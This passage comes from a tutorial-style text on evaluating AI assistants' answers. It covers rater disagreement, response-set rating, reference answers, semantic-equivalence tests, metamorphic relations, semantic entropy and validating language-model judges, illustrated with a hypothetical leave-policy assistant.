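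2. At least a month later, the same four read all the reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason supported its label.

The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. In one pair, the first sentence put the price of a newspaper insert as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put it as high as $5. One annotator had labelled the second sentence as following from the first, giving the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". In the second round, all four annotators rejected this reason, including the one who had written it.

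The annotators withdrew 11% of their own reasons, and alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of this increase is automatic, since discarding labels that other annotators reject is bound to raise agreement. The annotators had also read one another's reasons before reconsidering their own, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. Some disagreement remained after the stricter check, when the pairs still averaged 1.28 labels each. These pairs came from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement, and an ordinary set of answers would probably show less disagreement.

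Re-rating cannot detect a mistake that a rater makes consistently. A personnel officer who has not heard about the new limit will give the same wrong verdict next month. Written reasons can help expose the mistake, because someone else can check a statement such as "five days is the limit". Evaluators should collect reasons along with the first verdict, since a rater who has to explain it weeks later may invent a justification.

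Researchers can also let raters decline to judge. In a study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians could choose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to assess an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without that option, some physicians would have had to guess, and their guesses would have looked like medical disagreement.

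Discussion is most useful after raters have recorded their verdicts and reasons. If an officer shows a colleague the new policy and the colleague changes the verdict, the disagreement came from missing knowledge. If the colleague changes it without hearing a new fact or argument, the evaluator has learned little. Discussion can also create agreement by giving raters a convention that others do not share, as Lee and colleagues found with their pairs of raters.

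### Forced choice and response sets

Raters who hold the same opinions can still give different verdicts if the form allows only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, in which a rater picks a single option, with response-set rating, in which a rater marks every option that seems reasonable. In response-set rating, a rater can answer a yes-or-no question with "yes", "no" or both.

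Their model traces how opinions turn into forced-choice ratings. For a given answer, let θ* be the shares of raters who would hold each response set if they judged carefully. A matrix *E* gives the probability that a rater marks a different set by mistake, and a matrix *F* gives the probability that a rater with a particular set picks each option when allowed only one. The distribution of forced choices, *O*, is then:

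*O* = *F* (*E* θ*)

θ* records how people interpret the task, *E* adds their errors, and *F* adds the effect of making them choose. Guerdan and colleagues assume that *E* and *F* are the same for every rater. A panel with one strict member, like the panel that rated the exam assistant, may not meet this assumption.

In a hypothetical case, an employee opens a conversation with "Can I carry my leave over?" and the assistant replies, "You can carry over up to five days of annual leave, until 31 March." Two of ten raters think "correct" is the only reasonable verdict, because the answer is true and names the type of leave it covers. Another two think "incorrect" is the only reasonable verdict, because the answer leaves out parental leave. The other six think both verdicts are reasonable.

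If no rater makes a mistake and each of the six picks "correct" with probability *f*, the expected share of "correct" verdicts is 0.2 + 0.6*f*. The vote is 8 to 2 for "correct" if the six give the assistant the benefit of the doubt (*f* = 1), and 2 to 8 if they fail anything doubtful (*f* = 0). The majority label therefore differs between the two cases, even though the raters hold the same opinions in both.

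A rater's error would change the counts recorded before raters are forced to choose one label. If one of the six raters who marked both labels had overlooked the case for "incorrect", three raters would have marked only "correct", two only "incorrect" and five both. Counting every "both" as "incorrect" would then give 3 votes for "correct" and 7 for "incorrect".

An evaluator also cannot infer from the votes which labels each rater considers reasonable. The same 8–2 result could come from eight raters who consider only "correct" reasonable and two who consider only "incorrect" reasonable. Response sets distinguish the two cases. In the original case, eight of the ten raters find "correct" reasonable and eight find "incorrect" reasonable. In the second case, eight find "correct" reasonable and two find "incorrect" reasonable.

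### How forced choice can select the wrong judge

Evaluators who plan to replace human raters with a judge model usually test several models and keep the one that best matches the human majority. Guerdan and colleagues examined this practice with five commercial models rating toxicity in Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge by the usual measure.

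The next comparison tested the models on a practical task, deciding which texts to suppress. A text counted as toxic if a large enough share of raters would include "toxic" among the reasonable options, and each judge was scored on how often its decisions matched those based on the human ratings. The result depended on β, the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have found "toxic" reasonable. At β = 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still the best judge. At β = 0.3, Mistral Small was best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions matched the human ones 34.5% less often in relative terms.

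However, the human ratings in the dataset were all forced choices, so the β value of 0.3 was an assumption. Guerdan and colleagues consider it plausible because the two models that agreed most closely with people had values of 0.32 and 0.44. The other three models ranged from 0.04 to 0.11, and no value was measured in people. The 34.5% figure is therefore a possible loss from the usual method, not an observed one. Smaller values can also matter, since raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic texts when the cutoff was one half.

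The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. Some of the tasks concerned factual consistency, which is closer to correctness than toxicity is, but the researchers again had to model the human response sets.

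How far the result applies to correctness depends on the questions. Judgments of toxicity depend partly on the reader's attitudes, but few raters who had the policy and the full conversation could reasonably accept the reply to the expectant employee. For a question that opens a conversation, β might be high. A company can find out by asking raters for both a single verdict and a response set on a sample of answers. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, 100 such pairs of ratings were almost as useful for choosing a judge as response sets for every item.

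A simpler remedy is to add a third option, such as "both verdicts are reasonable", and tell raters exactly when to use it. It should be separate from "I don't know", so that raters who see two good interpretations aren't grouped with raters who haven't read the policy.

### One settled label or the distribution of ratings

Evaluators can reduce the ratings of each answer to one label or keep the whole distribution. A single label makes sense when the question has one right answer and somebody can establish it. Suppose the carry-over limit fell from five days to three, and seven of ten raters accept a reply that gives five because they have not heard about the change. The 7–3 split then reflects how many raters know the new limit, so an adjudicator with the current policy should overrule the majority.

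Majority voting takes less work than adjudication, but it can make a label look more secure than it is. Philipp and colleagues gave each of 3,600 questions to two physicians, and 2,770 of the 18,000 answers initially had no majority verdict. Ratings from another physician settled 91.6% of these. But three votes on two possible verdicts always produce a majority unless someone abstains, so the high figure is little evidence that the winning verdicts were right. If a dataset keeps only the final labels, readers also can't tell a 2–1 decision from a unanimous one.

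One reason to keep the distribution of ratings is that some disagreement among raters persists. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes disagreement within a group of experts from an evaluator's uncertainty about what the group thinks. More ratings reduce the uncertainty but not the disagreement. If experts are split 60–40, a judge model that predicts this split is correct, but scoring against a single label would treat the minority view as a mistake.

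Lail tested the distinction with three-sided dice of known bias, using rolls in place of ratings. As more rolls were revealed, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's own variability stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, near the true value of 0.892.

This affects which answers an evaluator should pay to have rated again. Three raters who split 2–1 and a hundred who split 67–33 give nearly the same approval rate, but its standard error is about 27 percentage points with three raters and 5 with a hundred. Lail compared several ways of choosing which items should get extra labels, using 3,113 sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. When a tenth of the items could get more labels, choosing those with the greatest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 14.3 for those with the fewest labels and 8.2 for those with the greatest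 overall uncertainty. On that evidence, an evaluator can get more ratings for the answers that have the fewest, and need not send every evenly split answer back to the experts.

A single label per answer can also hide a difference between two assistants. Suppose ten raters unanimously accept 80 of assistant A's 100 answers and unanimously reject the rest. They accept 80 of assistant B's 100 answers by 6 votes to 4 and unanimously reject the rest. Both assistants score 80% by majority vote, but the average approval rate is 80% for A and 48% for B. A company choosing between them should find out why raters disagree about B's answers, because it needs better-informed raters if the cause is missing knowledge, but may need an assistant that asks more clarifying questions if the cause is ambiguity.

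A settled label suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to correct a reply or count it as an error against the policy. When an answer is contested, evaluators can use the distribution of ratings to make decisions such as whether to revise a criterion and how to test a judge model on questions with several reasonable readings. They can compute a label from the individual ratings but can't recover the ratings from a label, so keeping the ratings lets them use both.

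A company still has to choose a rule for turning the ratings into a pass or fail. Of the ten raters, eight find a pass reasonable and eight find a fail reasonable. This answer would pass under a rule that passes any answer most raters could reasonably accept, but fail under a rule that fails any answer most raters could reasonably reject. More ratings would not settle which rule to use, because that depends on whether wrongly passing an answer harms employees more than wrongly failing one harms the company.

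## Comparing answers with references and with one another

Once people have settled on a correct answer to a question, an evaluator can store it as a reference and compare later answers with it. Judging whether an answer means the same as the reference is easier than judging whether it is correct. A rater who has never read the leave policy doesn't know whether the limit is five days, but can see that "up to five days" and "a maximum of 5 days" state the same limit. The comparison still depends on meaning, however, and programs that make it sometimes accept answers that differ in meaning from the reference and reject answers that match it.

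Two answers are semantically equivalent if they say the same thing in reply to the same question. The definition includes the question because the same words can be right for one question and wrong for another, as with the leave reply. Suppose the company stores "Yes, up to five days, until 31 March" as the reference for "Can I carry my leave over?" without the earlier messages. Any comparison will then accept this reply even when the earlier messages make it wrong, because it matches the reference. The company therefore has to store a reference for the whole conversation, not just its last line.

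### Five tests of equivalence

The table shows the results of five tests on two constructed pairs of answers. The first pair is the leave reply and a paraphrase of it, "You can keep a maximum of 5 days if you use them by the end of March." The second pair is "You can carry over five days of leave" and "You can carry over no days of leave." A good test should accept the first pair and reject the second. The last two rows assume that the model doing the test makes no mistakes.

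| Test | Leave reply and paraphrase | "Five days" and "no days" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Different | Different |
| Word overlap | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Embedding similarity | Usually high | Often high |
| Entailment in both directions | Same | Different |
| A model asked to compare | Same | Different |

Exact match treats two answers as equivalent only if their text is identical, usually after converting both to lowercase and removing punctuation. It works for answers that have one standard form, such as a date in the company's three-field record, but it rejects nearly every paraphrase of a whole sentence.

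Word overlap gives partial credit for shared words. A common version, called F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. The leave reply has 8 words, its paraphrase has 17, and they share only "days" and "March", so the score is 2 × 2/(8 + 17), or 0.16. The answers in the second pair have 8 words each and share 7, so their score is 2 × 7/(8 + 8), or about 0.88. The contradiction scores much higher than the paraphrase because the contradictory answers disagree through a single word and match in all the others.

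An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, such that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. Evaluators usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Comparing embeddings recognises many paraphrases that share few words, but it can also make opposite answers look alike. Suppose an embedding had only four numbers. The first three record how strongly the sentence concerns leave, carrying over and a number of days, and the fourth is positive if the employee may carry something over and negative if not. "Five days" might then be (3, 3, 3, 1) and "no days" (3, 3, 3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 26/28, or about 0.93, because they differ only in the fourth number, which records what the employee wanted to know. Real embeddings have hundreds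 or thousands of numbers without such clear labels, but a shared topic can outweigh a single "no" in the same way.

An evaluator also has to decide how high a similarity score two answers need to count as the same, and no cutoff suits every kind of answer. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) set a separate cutoff, from 0.80 to 0.95, for each of seven collections of questions.

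Similarity scores are hard to interpret. *A topic-aware evaluation of ChatGPT's semantic alignment with community answers* (Alsulami, 2026) compared 500 answers from GPT-3.5 with the answers that Yahoo! Answers users had voted best. It used BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the word in the other that has the most similar embedding. The average score was 0.824, which Alsulami takes as a sign of strong alignment with human judgement. But all 500 scores fell between 0.75 and 0.90, and 424 fell between 0.78 and 0.85. The average means little unless we know what an answer to a different question would have scored. Alsulami also acknowledges that BERTScore doesn't measure factual accuracy.

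One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If each entails the other, they are equivalent. Programs called natural language inference models estimate whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, but they don't prove it as Lean would. The leave reply and its paraphrase entail each other, while "five days" and "no days" contradict each other. Entailment also exposes omissions. "Yes, up to five days, until 31 March" entails "Yes, you can carry some over", but the shorter answer does not entail the longer one, because it leaves out the limit and the deadline.

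The remaining option is to give a language model the question and both answers and ask whether the answers agree. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a speech agent that answers questions about research papers. The references were a few words long and the agent replied in full sentences, so word overlap was low even for correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the answers instead, with instructions never to count a low overlap score against an answer and to accept paraphrases, expanded abbreviations and numbers in another notation. For yes-or-no questions, it was told to judge the position an answer took, whether or not the word "yes" appeared.

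The instructions also allow "44.55%" where the reference has "less than 50%". These answers are not equivalent, since the first entails the second but not the reverse. Evaluators often want this one-way entailment, because an answer may properly say more than the reference. But the reference can't confirm the added detail. An answer of "12%" would also match "less than 50%", even if the true figure were 44.55%.

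### Faulty references

All five tests depend on the reference being right, but references go out of date, as specifications do. If a company cuts its carry-over limit from five days to three and the reference still says five, an assistant that answers from the new policy will fail and one that repeats the old limit will pass. The company can catch this by recording which policy clause each reference depends on and reviewing those references whenever the clause changes.

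References can also be incomplete. Oh and colleagues checked whether the sentences their agent cited overlapped with the evidence that annotators had marked in each paper. They did for 90.7% of 643 correct answers about papers on language processing. The researchers read the 60 misses and found that most of the citations were close to the marked sentence or pointed to another sentence that supported the answer equally well. Papers often state a fact more than once, and the annotators had marked it in only one place. Counting these citations as valid raised the match rate to 98.0%.

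Some reference answers are wrong, even in well-known benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very hard questions on academic subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, which found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A system that answered all 99 correctly would therefore score about 84%, and scoring higher would require reproducing some of the errors. The review covered only text questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate for the whole benchmark may differ.

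Oh and colleagues gave their judge model a way to report a bad reference. It assigned one of four labels to each answer:

- *Correct*: the answer conveys the fact in the reference, or in any of the alternative references.
- *Partial*: the answer is on topic but lacks an important element.
- *Wrong*: the answer gives a different fact or takes the opposite position.
- *Gold_broken*: the reference itself cannot serve as one ("gold" is a common term for a reference answer).

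The judge had to apply the last label when no correct answer could have matched the reference. Some references consisted only of a citation placeholder such as "BIBREF19", which nobody would give as an answer. Others broke off before stating the relevant fact, or said "yes" when the question didn't call for a yes or no. If a reference broke off after stating the fact, the judge had to use it normally.

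Without the fourth label, a judge would have to mark good answers wrong or guess what the reference should have been. Oh and colleagues left broken items out of the denominator. Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions, getting 150 right and 30 wrong, and the other 20 have broken references. Its score is 150/180, or 83.3%, instead of 150/200, or 75.0%. The evaluator should also report the number of broken references, because a judge that called difficult questions broken would raise the score without any improvement in the answers. When comparing four models, Oh and colleagues dropped a question for all of them if the judge had called its reference broken for any of them. This keeps the comparison fair if the judge labels the same reference inconsistently.

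The scheme works best for references that are visibly defective. The judge was given the question, the references and the answer, but not the paper. A reference that gave the old limit of five days would look usable to such a judge, and an assistant that correctly said "three" would be marked wrong. In another part of the study, on what the agent said during conversations, Oh and colleagues gave the judge the full paper and told it to rely on the paper over the reference. A company can do the same with its current leave policy, but the judge would then be assessing correctness again instead of only comparing answers.

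Often nobody has written a reference. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes a way to build a substitute from several people's answers to the same questions. The method treats each answer as a vote, scores people by how similar their answers are to everyone else's, and repeats the vote with more weight on those who scored well. The weighted answers can then be used to judge a language model's answers to the same questions.

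The method assumes that each question has one correct answer, which rules out questions with several reasonable readings. It also depends on people making different mistakes. If ten employees each misremember the carry-over limit differently, the true limit may still be the most common answer. But if most of them remember last year's limit, the method will reward the mistake, just as a majority vote among raters would.

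### Metamorphic relations

An evaluator can also compare an assistant's answers with one another. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Terragni traces the idea to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. A program that squares numbers, for example, should return the same result for −*x* as for *x*. A tester can check this for any number without knowing its square. In general, for a system *f* and two inputs:

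*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

*R*ᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and *R*ₒ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. If *R*ᵢ holds and *R*ₒ does not, the test has found a violation. The table gives three constructed relations for the leave assistant.

| Change to the input | Example | Expected effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the question | "Can I carry my leave over?" becomes "Can I move my unused leave into next year?" | None |
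| Change the type of leave | "Annual" replaces "parental" throughout the earlier messages | The answer changes |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | "My desk is moving to the third floor" comes before the question | None |

The assistant in the running example passes the first test if it replies "Yes, up to five days" to both wordings, although both replies are wrong for the expectant employee. The second test catches the mistake, because an assistant that ignores the earlier messages will give the same reply about parental leave as about annual leave. The evaluator only needs to know that the two rules differ to conclude that at least one reply is wrong. But that too is a fact about the policy, and if the company later allowed employees to carry over five days of either type, the test would mark correct answers as wrong.

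Writing a sound relation takes care with language. The desk move is irrelevant to any question about leave, but "I'm expecting a baby" is irrelevant only if the employee has already specified annual leave. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives relations for nine aspects of language, including synonyms, typing errors and negation. Its formula for negation requires the opposite answer after the change. In the paper's example, "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" becomes "Would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so an assistant that correctly answered "no" to both would violate the formula.

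Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest test of the method on language models, described in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They reviewed 1,024 papers and catalogued 191 relations for language tasks. They then ran 36 of these in 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and a smaller open model, Hermes 2. The tests covered four tasks, including answering questions about a passage and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

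In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether "A man is playing at a concert" follows from "A man is playing the flute into the microphone." It correctly answered that neither sentence settles whether the other is true, since the man could be playing at home. Given paraphrases of both sentences, it answered that the concert sentence did follow. The researchers could detect this inconsistency without a reference answer.

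On average, 18% of the tests for a relation ended in a violation, with rates ranging from 0% to 80% across relations. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, at 14%. All three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The study's findings about the method are more useful.

Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 violations by hand, taking the same number from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real faults and 38% false alarms. At those rates, 1,000 tests would produce about 180 violations, of which about 112 would be real. Most of the false alarms came from changes to the input that were too large or too small. For example, a program meant to misspell a word slightly turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, so a different answer didn't indicate a fault in the model.

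Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The researchers used embeddings, with a similarity cutoff of 0.8 where two answers should agree and 0.4 where they should differ. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the program failed to recognise that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown". With the leave assistant, embeddings might lead to the opposite mistake. If the assistant correctly changed "five days" to "no days" for a different type of leave, the program might judge the two answers too similar and report that nothing had changed. A two-way entailment test would suit that relation better.

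Rerunning a failed test does not remove the false alarms. A model's mistake may not recur, but a badly altered question stays bad on every run. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times. Of the failures they had identified by hand as real faults, 21% recurred in all nine reruns, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input.

The datasets also had reference answers, so the researchers could see what the relations missed. The table gives the results for question answering, the closest of the four tasks to what an assistant does.

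| | First answer matches the reference | First answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 67% | 21% |
| Relation violated | 9% | 3% |

The model's answer to the original question was wrong in 24% of the tests, and checking the relation caught only an eighth of those errors. In most of the other cases, the model presumably made the same mistake twice. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been right, since the comparison with the reference used the same imperfect similarity score. In the 9% of tests where the relation failed but the first answer was right, any error was in the answer to the altered question, which had no reference of its own.

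The main advantage of metamorphic tests is that they are easy to repeat. One relation can apply to any number of questions, and nobody has to label the answers. Terragni recommends that developers start with five to ten relations written for their own system and run them whenever the model or the prompt changes. If the violation rate jumps from 12% to 20% after an update, something has probably got worse, even if a third of the violations are false alarms both before and after. The violation rate alone is a poor estimate of how often the assistant is wrong.

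### Semantic entropy

An even simpler method is to ask an assistant the same question several times and compare its answers. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so their answers can differ from run to run. If a model has learned the answer, its responses should keep the same meaning even when the wording changes, whereas made-up answers may differ in meaning. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used this idea to detect what they called confabulations. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines these as arbitrary and incorrect outputs, and notes that the method needs no labelled answers.

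The measure is called semantic entropy. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question *N* times.
2. Take the answers one at a time. If an answer and an existing group entail each other, put it in that group. Otherwise start a new group.
3. Divide the size of each group by *N* to get its share, *p*.
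4. Compute the entropy of the shares, SE = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

Suppose the expectant employee's question goes to the leave assistant ten times. Seven answers allow up to five days, two say that parental leave doesn't carry over, and one allows three days. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so:

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The result is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. In base 2, it would be 1.16 bits. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. An evaluator who sees 0.80 has reason to check the question by hand. Picking the most common answer would not have helped here because the group of seven is wrong.

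If all ten answers had allowed up to five days, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be −1 × ln 1, or 0. Ten correct answers would also give 0. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so it can't distinguish consistently correct answers from consistently wrong ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes semantic entropy as detecting a subset of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content in a model's output.

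High entropy doesn't always mean error either. If a question has several reasonable readings, the ten answers may differ and still all be true, because they respond to different readings of the question.

Long answers need a different treatment because two long answers almost never say exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests one claim at a time. A natural language inference model classifies each of 25 further answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and these three labels define the groups. If all 25 answers contradict the claim, they form a single group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had supported it. An evaluator should therefore check which label the answers share as well as the entropy.

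### Later tests of semantic entropy

The method's usefulness depends on how often models repeat their mistakes. Pawar and colleagues measured this on seven collections of questions with four models ranging from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, normally sampling ten answers to each question. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, 39% in a set of ambiguous questions and 99% in a set of financial summaries had answers that all fell into one group, which gave them an entropy of 0.

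The researchers also measured how well each method separated wrong answers from right ones. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven collections and did no better than chance on several of them.

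Part of the problem was how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used embedding similarity instead of two-way entailment, and the financial texts contained names that were easy to confuse, so two summaries that differed only in a name or a figure could easily have ended up in the same group. When the researchers skipped the grouping and computed a related entropy directly from the similarities, the score on the financial summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75 for GPT-5.4, because the grouping had discarded real differences between the answers. The same change made almost no difference on the ambiguous questions (0.62 to 0.63).

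Pawar and colleagues tried a second signal, the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. A model may give the same wrong answer ten times and still assign a low probability to the crucial word each time. A score based on these probabilities did better than ordinary semantic entropy on all seven collections for GPT-5.4, with values from 0.56 to 0.81. But it also failed when a model was confidently wrong. Depending on the collection, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations that fell into one group scored as more certain than the typical correct answer.

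Combining the two signals in a trained classifier gave the best result in nearly half of the comparisons. But training the classifier requires someone to label answers as right or wrong, which is the work the method was meant to avoid. None of the 13 methods tested was best in every comparison. Each collection had at most 200 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

### Humanity's First Exam

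Repeated questions are also useful when the right answers are known, because a single try can hide how often a model fails. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers scored the models in three ways:

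- how often a single try was correct;
- how often at least one of several tries was correct;
- how often the model was correct consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. All five reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When Kelly and colleagues required consistency, the five averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models' scores fell much further. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

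A test that requires several successes produces lower scores than a test that requires one. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure is still the relevant one for a company whose assistant will answer the same question for hundreds of employees.

These scores don't show how models handle easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues wrote a family only if at least one of five models had failed its first question in four tries, and they preferred questions where a failure would seem absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. An assistant that answers typed questions about leave may well be more consistent, but the company would have to test it on its own questions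 to know.

This benchmark counts a model as consistent only if it is consistently right, so a model that gave the same wrong answer throughout a family would score zero on it. Semantic entropy and metamorphic tests don't use reference answers, so they would miss those errors. They are better suited to the errors of the five best models, which could solve every family at least some of the time and so must sometimes have contradicted themselves.

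### Agreement as evidence

If an assistant gives two incompatible answers to the same question, understood in the same way, at least one of them must be wrong, and an evaluator can know this without knowing which. Agreement between answers doesn't prove that they are correct, because they may all come from the same outdated policy or the same misreading of "my leave".

Agreement among answers can still be weak evidence of correctness. Suppose a company asks its assistant 1,000 questions ten times each, and the first answer is wrong for 100 of them. The ten answers disagree in meaning for 40 of those 100 questions and for 90 of the other 900. The first answer is therefore wrong for 40 of the 130 questions with inconsistent answers (31%) and 60 of the 870 with consistent answers (6.9%), compared with 10% overall.

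If raters check only the 130 inconsistent cases, they will find errors quickly but miss 60 of the 100. The company should also have them check a random sample of the consistent answers against the policy, because further comparing those answers with one another would not reveal the errors.

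## Using a language model as judge and correcting for its errors

People can check only a small share of an assistant's answers against the policy. A judge model can rate all of them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the basic arrangement as a function:

ŷ = *J*(*x*, *C*)

Here *x* is the answer, *C* is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the judge's verdict. For the leave reply, *C* might contain the conversation, the current policy and a rubric. The verdict is only an estimate of what careful people would decide, so evaluators have to measure how often it is wrong.

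*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the trade-off between having a judge compare two answers and having it score one at a time. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of assistants, so ten assistants make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring single answers avoids this growth, but it may miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. A company that wants to know how often its assistant is correct needs verdicts on single answers.

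### Building and testing a judge

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Write the prompt from the rubric, one criterion at a time.
2. Choose what the judge receives besides the answer.
3. Ask for reasons, followed by a verdict in a fixed format.
4. Run the judge on a validation set, which is a set of answers that people have already rated.
5. Read the disagreements and revise the prompt.
6. Fix the prompt and the model, and test them once on rated answers held back from the earlier steps.

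A constructed prompt for the leave assistant might read:

> Read the whole conversation, the current leave policy and the assistant's last reply. State which type of leave the employee is asking about, and quote the message that shows it. Find the policy clause for that type of leave. Compare the reply with the clause. End with one word: CORRECT, INCORRECT or UNCLEAR.

The general criteria can be supplemented with question-specific guidance. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, gives the judge marked passages for each question that indicate what to look for in an answer. The paper still compares the judge with human experts, because even detailed instructions don't guarantee that the judge will grade as the experts do.

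Asking the judge for reasons helps with step 5. If the judge passes the reply about annual leave, its reasons may show that it took the question to be about annual leave. The developer can then check whether the prompt included the earlier messages. But the reasons are also generated text and may not reflect what produced the verdict.

The developer needs the held-back answers because revising the prompt fits it to the validation set. Suppose a developer tries twenty prompts that are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors. On 200 answers, the best of the twenty will typically score about 90% by luck. A single test on new answers removes this advantage, but only if the developer doesn't revise the prompt after seeing the result.

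The evaluator should report both the share of correct answers and the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepted in that test. When most answers are correct, overall agreement can be high even if the judge accepts many of the incorrect ones, so the held-back set needs enough incorrect answers to measure this false-acceptance rate. With 30 of them, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

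### How accuracy varies with what the judge receives

Some judges agree with people almost perfectly. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to judge one-sentence answers to factual questions. A human annotator labelled 50 answers from each model for each type of question. The judge agreed with the annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several. For both types, the prompt contained the correct answer or answers, so the judge only had to compare the model's answer with them. Agreement was 100% on deliberately ambiguous questions, where the judge received no reference. It had to decide whether the model had asked for clarification or committed to an answer, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

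Longer answers are harder to judge even with a reference. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested answers to real questions about South Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o compared each answer with the official reply from the National Fire Agency, and its verdicts matched human ratings 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. As a result, it passed only 62.1% of the answers, while human raters judged 72.0% correct.

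*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, in which 54 judge models scored 1,994 answers against references and three people rated the same answers. The human raters' kappa with one another averaged 0.80, and 27 of the judges agreed with the raters about as closely or slightly more closely. The first test kept the 36 judges whose scores correlated at least 0.80 with the human average. Nine of these failed the stricter test based on kappa, because a judge can rank answers as people do and still give the wrong scores. For example, if a judge always scores answers 0.3 points too low, the correlation is unaffected, but the evaluator will underestimate the assistant.

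Judges can also do much better on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, tested six judges on 300 answers from a chatbot about Vietnamese news. A language model had written the reference answers from the articles, and three people had labelled each chatbot answer as true, false or not given. The judges used three kinds of prompt:

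- a single prompt that asked for the label directly;
- a fixed sequence, which asked whether the chatbot had declined to answer, then how its answer differed from the reference, and then whether the difference mattered;
- an adaptive prompt, which let the judge set and answer up to three questions of its own.

The table gives the share of each type of answer that the judges labelled correctly, averaged over the six.

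| Prompt | True answers (239) | False answers (30) | Non-answers (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 95% | 74% | 76% |
| Fixed sequence | 94% | 67% | 93% |
| Adaptive questions | 89% | 88% | 69% |

Dang and colleagues consider the fixed sequence the most stable method, and it was best at recognising non-answers. The adaptive prompt was better at identifying false answers but mislabelled more of the true ones. These differences are uncertain because, with only 30 false answers, a single one changes the score by more than 3 points.

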